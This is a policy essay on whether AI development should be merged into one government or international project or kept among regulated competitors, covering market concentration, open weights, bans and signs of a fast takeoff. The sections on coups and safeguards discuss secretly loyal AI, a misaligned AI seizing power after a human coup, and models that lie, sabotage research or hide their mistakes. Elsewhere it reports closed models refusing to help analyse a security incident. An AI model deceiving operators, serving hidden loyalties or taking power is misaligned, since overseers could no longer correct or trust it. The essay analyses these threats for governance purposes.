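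The market for language-model services has so far become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the market a score of 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper classes 2,086 as moderate, but American merger guidelines have treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023.

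Developers also depend on a few suppliers. The three largest cloud companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain. A supplier can absorb a developer without formally buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, which attracted the attention of antitrust authorities.

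Keeping AI dispersed may therefore require active policy. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards that let customers switch models easily, stronger powers to block acquisitions, and a duty to serve all customers on fair terms, as electricity companies must. They also suggest compulsory sharing of research, to stop a leading firm from extending its lead with AI that speeds up its own development. Compulsory sharing is less necessary if self-improvement is weak, but training costs would still favour large firms.

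If costs ever meant the market could support only one developer, splitting it up would waste money. Regulating its prices and access would make more sense, and would not require the government to run the company or ban competitors.

### Can a small lead last?

A developer can become dominant without explosive growth. If two firms start at the same size and grow by 30% and 20% a year, the faster one will be about five times as large as the other after twenty years.

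Computer chips are a real example. IBM chose Intel's processors for its first personal computer, and within ten years Intel had 80–90% of the market. tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, describes how Intel's rival AMD won about a quarter of the market in the mid-2000s and then lost most of it. AMD recovered only after Intel had stagnated for a decade.

Customers' habits can protect an AI company in the same way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that many users keep paying several times the price of open models, which suggests that switching is hard. A leading developer might also favour its own products. For example, if it sold legal software, it could give slower service to a rival legal software firm that uses its model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) shows mathematically how this can be profitable, although it assumes one dominant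 supplier. There were three major suppliers in April 2026, so a badly treated customer could leave.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the usual reply, that dominance rarely lasts because new firms and inventions displace the old. OpenAI's loss of nearly half its market share in three years supports this. But Intel's example shows that temporary dominance can last decades, long enough for a company to gain a lot of political influence.

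States are a greater worry, because a government with slightly better AI for surveillance could use it to suppress the opposition that would otherwise remove it from office. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance and concentrated power are more important than AI catastrophes. Centralising AI would add to this danger, since the body in charge would start with no domestic rival.

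### The open-weights dispute of 2026

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which had become very popular. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories included OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models.

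The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, let customers avoid depending on one supplier and let outsiders find and fix weaknesses. They warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also acknowledged that developers can't recall weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace.

An incident that month supported their point about defence. When Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the models refused for security reasons. The company used open models on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The case shows why defenders need more than one source of AI, though it doesn't show that they gain more from open models than attackers do. Companies also have commercial interests in this debate. Nvidia sells more chips when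 there are more models, while cheap open models could reduce the profits of companies such as Anthropic.

Anthropic did not sign, and three days later Amodei wrote in its reply that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubted the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted to settle the question with tests.

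Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open model that fails the compulsory tests. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw it later, so the model might be safe enough to sell even if an equally capable open one would not be. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The tests might then effectively ban the best open models, even though nobody had asked for a ban.

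Choosing which developers to test is also difficult. In a June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed safety duties only for developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This spares start-ups and universities. But if Matsuoka is right that copying older models will cost about $5 million, a small company could release a dangerous model without reaching either financial limit. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually be necessary.

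Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but argues against banning them in advance. He expects hacking to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to respond long before it could bring down the internet. Most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, he argues, and AI will double their effectiveness before it increases it a thousandfold, so a small attack would lead to a ban before a huge one became possible. Campaigning for a ban now would use up political support that AI safety advocates need for dangers that come without warning.

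Alexander recognises that this might fail if attacks are rare and AI improves fast. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. If AI takes ten years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is over 99%. If it takes six months, the chance is only 22%. His argument is therefore much stronger if growth is slow. A ban after the first attack could prevent the release of more dangerous models, though it could not recall the one the attacker used.

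As of mid-October, the American government had not banned Chinese open-weight models and was relying on milder measures, such as limits on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on an Alibaba model.

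### Which central powers leave room for many developers?

If AI grows like an ordinary technology, putting its development under one body would be a mistake. Misuse, natural monopoly and lasting leads are real problems, but a government can address them without becoming or choosing the only developer. It needs enough authority to enforce rules on very large companies.

Self-driving cars show how regulated competition can work. Several companies developed them under regulators who could revoke their licences. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the threat of revocation helped make safety profitable.

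| Central power | Effect on competition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law and fair access | Helps smaller developers survive | Compulsory sharing could spread dangerous methods |
| Safety rules for uses such as driving | Everyone competes under the same rules | Regulators may act too late |
| Safety tests for highly capable models | Many developers remain if they can afford the tests | Open models may fail where closed ones pass |
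| Official control over who may use a model | Many firms build models, but officials choose the customers | Favouritism |
| A ban on open weights | Only closed developers remain | Defenders depend on a few companies |
| A single project | None | Nobody can turn to a rival |

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that a government is taking extraordinary powers: it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Each sign means the government needs a stronger justification. Compulsory testing shows the first two, but a legislature could debate it and courts could review it. An emergency order to merge all AI developers would show all three.

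Government control over access to AI models deserves particular suspicion because it can centralise power while many companies still appear to compete. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest American models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. A government that controlled access could reward its supporters even if it owned no data centres.

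Even well-designed safety rules can reduce competition if they are expensive. A $20 million test would add about 0.1% to the cost of a $20 billion training run, but would cost four times as much as a $5 million copy of an older model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), warns that restrictions may favour large companies and recommends regulating capability and risk instead of openness alone. Exempting small developers from tests is unsafe if they can make dangerous models. The government could instead pay for their tests, so that the cost doesn't stop them from building models.

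## If one developer could become dominant, should there be a single project?

Fast, local growth makes a single project more useful, because there is a race to stop, but also more dangerous, because whoever ran it would control far more powerful AI. The case against merging AI developers when growth is slow therefore doesn't settle whether to merge them when one could become dominant.

If fast growth means that competition among five companies is bound to end with one of them in charge of everything, the choice is between a single project designed in advance and whichever company wins. A merger then wouldn't destroy a lasting balance of power. But if rules could keep the five companies roughly level, a merger would create the dominance that people feared.

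### What a single project could do

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single project in 2024, in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge of building superintelligence and the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily. The arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, except that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still competitors.

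One advantage of a merged project is that it could pause for longer without losing its lead. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest American rival and seven months ahead of China, the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI found. If its newest model shows signs of deceiving its operators, the company can pause for a month to investigate before the American rival catches up. A project that included both companies could pause for seven months before China caught up. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead, and notes that separate companies could do it only by coordinating.

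A merger might also lengthen the lead. If three companies have 40, 30 and 30 units of computing power, together they could train a model with 100 units, two and a half times what the largest has alone.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. The American military could already seize power, he observes, but the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. By contrast, he says, the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

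Security is another reason for government involvement. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models unless the government helped it vet staff and guard data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. If so, a hasty merger of the laboratories could bring spies into the new project.

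Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he rejects it for an intelligence explosion. He thinks officials might then have only days to decide whether to delay a training run by three months, with ambiguous safety test results and a report that China had just stolen the last model. He isn't confident that a government project would cope either, but he thinks leaving start-ups in charge would be worse.

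Later in 2024, Congress received a similar-sounding proposal from one of its advisory bodies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which called for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies under defence procurement rules.

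According to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite its name, the programme could therefore pay several rivals to race one another. It might speed up American AI without providing the main safety benefit of Aschenbrenner's version, which is that someone would have the ability to stop.

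### Does every extra project add to the danger?

A reader of Forethought's note on whether there should be just one Western AGI project gave another argument for merging. The reader compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and catastrophic balls, an image Bostrom had used for inventions in general. On this view, more projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance of catastrophe, even if no developer is in a hurry.

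Suppose each dangerous attempt to build AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five independent attempts then have a 23% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. But a single project that built five generations of AI might also make five such attempts, so the number of attempts matters more than the number of organisations. The attempts may not be independent either. If five projects use the same training method and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the total risk stays at 5%.

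One of the note's authors, apparently Tom Davidson, replied that one good project might also make the others safe. It could discover how to make advanced AI safe and share the method, or provide such clear evidence that present methods fail that everyone would have to change them. If each of five independent projects has a 40% chance of such a discovery, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors.

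The worst project matters more than the best one if a dangerous AI could do damage faster than safe ones could prevent it. The author guessed that the best project matters more now and for the next few years. That could reverse once AI can design weapons with no good defence against them, and a fast takeoff would bring that point closer. In a later exchange, the author was more worried about racing but still thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

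### Why might a merger provoke China?

In their December 2024 note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept that merging American projects would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have some reason to be careful, because they examine one another's products and customers may prefer safer AI.

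The evidence that customers reward safety is weak. In 2025, a reader pointed out that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that people, including the reader, still used them because they were more capable. The author who replied agreed, but doubted that a government project would do much better unless responsible people designed and led it.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A longer American lead would reduce the pressure to hurry. If a merger extended it from seven months to ten, the United States would have three more months for safety work. But Chinese leaders might take the merger as a sign that America considered AGI decisive and intended to dominate. They might then merge their own companies, perhaps more efficiently, and the lead could shrink back to seven months or less. They might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut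 off the supply of chips.

Another reader objected that a model with a given capability is equally worth stealing no matter who built it. Hadshar apparently replied that the merger itself would change what China believed about AGI. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how Chinese leaders would think. Hadshar and Davidson also admit that China may not have enough chips to respond effectively. They add that it might be politically difficult to pause a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

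Merging could also make theft either more or less likely. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the model of any company it attacks. If it attacks three companies independently, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one model. Even if dividing its effort cuts its chance against each company to 33%, its chance of getting at least one is still about 70%. A merged project with the same security would have a 50% chance of losing its model, but it might attract a heavier attack. If that raised the agency's chance above 70%, merging would have made theft more likely.

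A merged project might also be larger than the companies it replaced combined. Three companies with 100 staff each have 300 people who could leak secrets, whereas a national project might hire 1,000. The government could instead protect the companies separately, or require them to protect themselves. In a reply to readers, one author expected that the government could raise two to five projects from the second or third of five security levels to the fourth, or perhaps the fifth.

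### How one project could make a coup easier

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Nobody outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. The project would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, so it could keep them and charge high prices for weaker ones. And because there is only one president, the government would probably become more entangled with a single project than with any one of several.

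Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need fewer people to cooperate.

This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument from constitutional tradition. Courts and generals have restrained governments partly because governments depended on people who could refuse to obey. Their record is therefore poor evidence of how well they would restrain a government with an automated army.

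A leader might openly order the AI to obey only them. Insiders might instead secretly train it to serve them, perhaps by giving advice that subtly favours their interests. This hidden loyalty could pass to later models if AI helps train its successors. A small group might also have sole use of an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking and planning. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are both easier to arrange in a single project, because no rival has comparable AI and few outsiders could detect the tampering. But competition could also help plotters, because an executive racing other companies has an excuse to skip the usual checks.

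A human coup could also make it easier for AI to take over. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* reasoned that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. An AI whose goals differed from those its operators intended (a misaligned AI) could then keep the power for itself. If this is right, a merger that made coups more likely would lose some of the safety it gained by ending the race.

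### Which safeguards might hold?

Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a single project from ignoring its own rules once it had enormous power. Competing companies sell their models because they would otherwise lose business, whereas a monopoly would sell its models only because of a policy that the people in charge could reverse. Safeguards are more likely to last if outsiders can enforce them without the project's cooperation.

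| Safeguard | How it limits the project | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on lobbying, advertising and media investment | Courts can punish attempts to gain political influence | The government that enforces the law may also control the project |
| Private firms that adapt and sell the models | The public can choose between several sellers | The project withholds its best models |
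| Outside checks for secret loyalties | Independent experts can expose tampering | The project gives them a different model to examine |
| Dividing the model weights among several countries | No country can use the stored copy alone | The project has to reassemble the weights to run the model |
| Switches that disable the data centres | Partners can stop the project by force | They may act too late, or use the threat for their own ends |
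| A second project with comparable AI | Another group can detect and resist abuse | The two may collude, or one may pull ahead |

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends dividing the weights by a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among countries. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it. The first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). One point alone is useless, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two countries can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key. With a more complicated curve, the method can require five or nine countries to cooperate.

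But this protects only stored copies. While the model is running, its weights are on the project's own machines, where an insider might copy them. The switches can stop running machines but cannot recover a copy that someone has already taken. All these controls would have to be in place before the project had overwhelming power, because afterwards it would have little reason to accept them.

### How firm is the verdict against merging?

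Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They are more confident that nobody should be certain a merger would be good. They also think the design of the project, or of the rules for several projects, matters much more than how many projects there are.

Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends on the relative size of risks that they did not model. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the merger lowers it to 8%, and the combined risk rises by three points. If the chance is 50%, the merger lowers it to 40%, and the combined risk falls by five points. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. People who share MIRI's pessimism could accept everything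 else in their analysis and still prefer a merger.

This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which is also disputed. One reader would rather have almost any group of humans in charge than lose control to AI. In reply, an author suggested that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Another reader thought the note had missed the main benefit of a merger, which is that a large government project would be slow. The reader's example was nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying different reactor designs, but then most of the funding went to ever larger doughnut-shaped reactors called tokamaks, and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion was slow because it needed better magnets and materials. If bureaucracy did slow AI down, safety researchers would have more time, but China might catch up. Apparently Davidson also objected that bureaucracy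 would make the project less competent at safety work.

Hadshar and Davidson list other ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several projects at once, or regulation might fail to stop American companies from racing. In either case, a merger would look better. Both possibilities depend on what a government can do in practice, so comparing a merger with other arrangements is more useful than judging mergers in general.

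| Arrangement | Who could pause development | Who might misuse the strongest AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American project | Its leaders or the president | The same people | It may provoke China |
| One project shared by several countries | The members, by voting | The largest member, or the project's staff | Governments have to agree and then keep their promises |
| Several projects under a regulator | The regulator | A company that escapes the rules | Officials have to keep up with the companies |
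| A ban or pause | The law, until governments change it | Anyone who builds it secretly | Every capable country has to take part |

### Could several countries share one project?

The international proposal is meant to keep the benefits of a monopoly while preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought bases it on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would forbid any other training run of more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approved it and inspectors checked that the model would be unable to automate much AI research.

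The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The remaining 33% would go to other countries and to investors, though companies could not vote. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which principles the AI must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision if they all agreed.

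The other members could therefore block an American plan to make the AI loyal to the president. But they couldn't vote to restrain the project against America's wishes, since they would have only 48% of the votes. To restrain it, they would depend on switches that let each founder's leaders disable the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The author expects that America might refuse these switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

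Other countries have some ways to persuade the United States to share control. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips. Such threats would be more believable if governments thought an intelligence explosion was near and that they might otherwise lose all their power.

China could join the project, though not as a founder. If it stayed outside but didn't attack members or train large models without permission, it would still receive some of the profits and could buy access to some of the AI. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. These terms make the project less threatening to China than a purely American one, but China would have to trust a promise from countries it could not outvote.

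The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. A time limit lets people revise decisions they made before they understood the technology. But in a fast takeoff, the entire intelligence explosion could take less than five years. Members might then be negotiating with an organisation that no longer needed their consent, so the deadline would protect them only if they still held the switches or had comparable AI of their own.

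The author tentatively favoured such a project but has since become more hesitant. One reason is that a software intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be fairly muted. Another is that companies may make AI safe simply because doing so is profitable. Both reasons reduce the value of a monopoly that could slow AI down, while the risk of concentrating power remains.

### Can a regulator do the same job?

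Most of the benefits of a single project come from an authority that can make every developer wait. A regulator with that power could order the leading American companies to stop for seven months, just as a merged project could stop itself. The regulator could also limit the number of dangerous attempts and require strong protection against spies. The only benefit that requires a merger is pooling chips and researchers. The possibility of one developer becoming dominant is therefore a good reason to give governments the power to halt AI development, but a much weaker reason to merge the developers.

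The reader who proposed the urn argument objected that such heavy regulation amounts to centralisation. It does centralise the power to permit training runs, and a corrupt regulator could favour one company. But officials who can forbid a training run do not own a superhuman AI, and the companies they regulate can take them to court. Those officials would find a coup considerably harder to organise than if they ran the only project.

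A regulator would also have to stop any company from getting too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, competitors could always buy a model about a year behind the frontier, or about five weeks behind if growth became ten times as fast. The rule would thus allow a shorter lead just as each month of lead became more valuable. But every sale would create another copy of the weights that spies could steal.

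Aschenbrenner objects that regulators could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. This is a serious worry, since officials would have to understand results that even the researchers found ambiguous. But a government that could not follow three companies might not be able to follow one large project either, and it would have lost the rival experts who could tell it when something was wrong. A merger makes more sense if companies are likely to evade a pause, because staff in a single project gain less by secretly continuing. Even then, keeping two projects might let each check the other.

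### Could governments forbid it instead?

Governments could also decide that nobody should build superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, much like those who illegally develop nuclear weapons, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

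Unlike a single project, a ban leaves neither a company nor a government with superintelligence to misuse. But it also gives up the benefits of superintelligence, and it stops development only where it applies. If the United States stopped for a year while China continued at its usual pace, a seven-month Chinese lag would become a five-month Chinese lead. The bill would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

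The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and some existing models might qualify. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) makes this objection in its title. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion describes the danger more directly but is difficult to test safely.

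The bill had not become law by early December. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies supported it. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

A narrower law could ban only recursive self-improvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning such a bill in late September. It would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, and would add criminal penalties. In November, Reason reported that Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The ban was still a proposal in early December.

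This approach targets the loop that could let one developer pull far ahead, while leaving people free to use AI in medicine or engineering. It is hard to decide how much AI help to allow. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a ban on all AI assistance would force the company to go back to older ways of working. A ban on complete automation would be easier to accept but might achieve little, because by Amdahl's law research could still go up to ten times as fast with 10% of the work reserved for people.

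Enforcement would require inspectors inside the companies, because AI research can speed up long before anyone releases a new model. The inspectors would need to know how people and AI divide the research. They would have to regulate how companies use their models as well as what the models can do, since an AI that can write software for a hospital can also write software for training its successor.

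## Can the choice wait until the growth of AI is better known?

Mergers, regulators and bans all take time to set up, and nobody yet knows how AI will grow. Merging AI developers would be a serious mistake if AI keeps growing like an ordinary technology, but leaving them separate might be a worse one if a single developer could come to dominate. A government can compare the two mistakes by how likely and how harmful each would be.

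### How likely does local dominance have to be?

Suppose that only two outcomes are possible. In the first, several developers stay roughly level, and centralising AI causes a loss C through higher prices, missed inventions and unchecked power. In the second, takeoff is fast and local, and failing to centralise causes a loss D. C and D measure how much worse the wrong choice turns out than the right one. Let q be the probability of a fast local takeoff.

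A government that centralises AI is wrong only in the ordinary world, so its expected loss is (1 − q)C. A government that leaves AI dispersed is wrong only if takeoff is fast and local, so its expected loss is qD. Centralising is better if qD is larger than (1 − q)C. Adding qC to both sides gives q(C + D) > C, and therefore:

q > C/(C + D)

If C is 1 and D is 3, centralising is better once q exceeds 25%. If D is only 0.5, q has to exceed about 67%. Two people who both put q at 40% could therefore disagree about whether to centralise, because one fears a dominant company more than a government monopoly and the other doesn't.

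The probability q is also lower than the chance of a fast takeoff, since the takeoff has to be local as well. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, and thinks 40% of fast takeoffs would be local, should put q at 20%, which is below both thresholds.

All this assumes that centralising would help in a fast local takeoff, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt. Suppose it would instead make that world worse by 0.5. Leaving AI dispersed would then have no expected loss, while centralising would have an expected loss of (1 − q) + 0.5q. That is above zero for any value of q, so no forecast of fast growth could justify centralising.

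The formula is misleading in such cases. If D is −3, C + D is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The resulting threshold of −50% seems to mean that any q is high enough, when in fact none is. It therefore makes sense to ask whether centralising would help in a fast local takeoff before asking how likely one is.

### What waiting could gain and lose

A government could also leave AI dispersed for now and centralise it if a fast local takeoff seemed to be starting. Suppose q is 30%, C is 1 and D is 3. Centralising at once has an expected loss of 0.7, and never centralising has a loss of 0.9. If the government would get a usable warning in half of all fast local takeoffs, waiting has an expected loss of 0.45. A 20% chance of a false alarm in the ordinary world would raise this to 0.59, which is still the lowest of the three. Without false alarms, waiting beats centralising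 at once if the chance of a usable warning is above 22%.

Even 22% may be optimistic, because a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. If a law takes 18 months to pass and AI progress has become ten times as fast, developers will make what used to be 15 years of progress before the law passes. In September, Chan and colleagues argued that governments should therefore prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence arrives. Some legal and physical safeguards take years to build.

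A premature merger might be just as hard to correct. A government splitting up a single project would have to transfer the project's staff, chips and model weights to new rivals, against the wishes of people who might by then be very powerful. If the split could recover half of the loss C, the 25% threshold would fall to 14%, making an early merger a more reasonable gamble. If the monopoly were permanent, C would include all the harm it ever did.

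Wrongly centralising AI and wrongly leaving it dispersed can both become irreversible, but at different times. A merger might be hard to undo from the day it happens, whereas leaving AI dispersed closes off other choices only when one developer gets too far ahead to stop, and nobody knows when that would be.

### Why past growth can't settle the question

No amount of waiting would prove whether AI's growth is an explosion, which Ord defines as growth towards a singularity. He shows that, without strong assumptions about how improvement depends on capability, growth over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on every later round of improvement.

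Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, then in 11, then in 10. The doublings might keep getting shorter, or every later one might take 10 months because developers can't train models any faster. The record for the first 33 months would be the same in both cases. A record that shows no acceleration is no more conclusive, because a feedback loop that has been too weak to speed up progress may become strong enough when AI learns to do one more part of the research.

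Near the borderline, long-run growth also depends heavily on tiny differences in p, the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Capability, A, eventually grows as the thousandth power of time if p is 0.999, but becomes infinite on a particular date if p is 1.001. While capability rises a thousandfold, the proportional growth rate falls by about 0.7% in the first case and rises by about 0.7% in the second. No existing test of AI could detect changes that small.

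Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence that an explosion is coming, and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether p is changing, and at how far and how quickly generation times could fall. He thinks METR's time horizon is probably the wrong measure for this purpose, because an AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon but might lack creativity or be unable to learn from a few examples.

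However, governments don't need proof of an explosion in Ord's sense, because progress that became ten times faster and then levelled off could still give one developer a decisive lead. It is more practical to base decisions on how fast AI is improving now and whether other developers are keeping up.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Raises the chance of a fast local takeoff | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
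| Generation times | The time between models falls from months to weeks | It stops falling, so growth may be fast but no longer accelerates |
| AI's share of research | AI takes over the last human tasks, such as choosing projects | People still choose the projects and can't keep up with checking results |
| Spending on experiments | Developers find improvements faster without more chips for experiments | Progress rises only as fast as spending on experiments |
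| Gap between internal and public models | The leader keeps models that are far better than those it sells | The leader releases new models soon after training them |
| Followers' lag | It stays at four months while progress speeds up | It shrinks as fast as progress speeds up |

Very short generation times would not be a reason to centralise AI if followers kept pace with the leader, because takeoff would be fast but not local. A long lag between leader and followers would matter less if growth was slow.

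How much a sign should change q depends on how much more likely it is in one world than in the other. Suppose a government puts q at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a sign that is three times as likely in a fast local takeoff as in the ordinary world. The odds become 3 to 4, and q rises to 43%. That justifies centralising if the threshold is 25%, but not if it is 67%. A second sign of the same strength would raise q to 69% if it were independent of the first. But many of these signs have a common cause. For example, a company that automates its research will probably also shorten its generation times, so seeing both signs should raise q to less than 69%.

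AI companies hold most of the necessary figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could begin to track. One is how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own research. If the amounts for customers and for internal AI both double, the company may just be growing. If the amount for internal AI rises tenfold while the amount for customers only doubles, AI is probably doing more of the research.

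Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. A company that spends $2 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, including staff, has a share of 67%. If its computing costs rise to $6 billion, the share rises to 86%. This might mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share would rise just as much if the same chips had tripled in price. The number of research staff can also be a misleading measure, because companies may hire more people as AI makes each of them more productive, until AI can do the whole job.

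Software could also record how researchers spend their time, for instance by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to checking AI-written code would be good evidence of automation. But staff might reasonably object to the surveillance, and the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking.

Other measures concern safety more than speed. Companies could record how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as which training runs to start, and how often it tries to sabotage research or hide its mistakes. If both were rising, that would be a good reason to slow every developer down, but not much of a reason to merge them, since the merged project would have the same untrustworthy AI.

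Chan and colleagues warn in their March paper that many of these measures show automation only after it has happened. The measures may also change very little at the most important moment. By Amdahl's law, increasing the share of research that AI does instantly from 50% to 55% raises the maximum speed-up only from 2 times to 2.2. At 95% the maximum is 20 times, and automating the last five percentage points removes the limit. An alarm that went off only after a large jump in automation would miss this final step.

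The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate how much they have automated if they feared the government would intervene. The figures would therefore need outside checks, as well as common definitions.

### Which measures keep both options open?

A government can prepare for fast growth without first deciding whether to centralise AI. The least burdensome way is to make reporting compulsory. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But according to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which figures to report.

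Their September paper suggests that companies report to governments and outside auditors on what limits their progress, how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal AI. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Some of this is commercially sensitive. The March paper suggests that governments could collect such figures in confidence and perhaps publish only totals for the industry.

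Auditors could go further and test models before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies. The US regulators of nuclear power and national banks already supervise companies in similar ways. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or passes some fixed level of ability, so smaller developers would avoid most of the cost.

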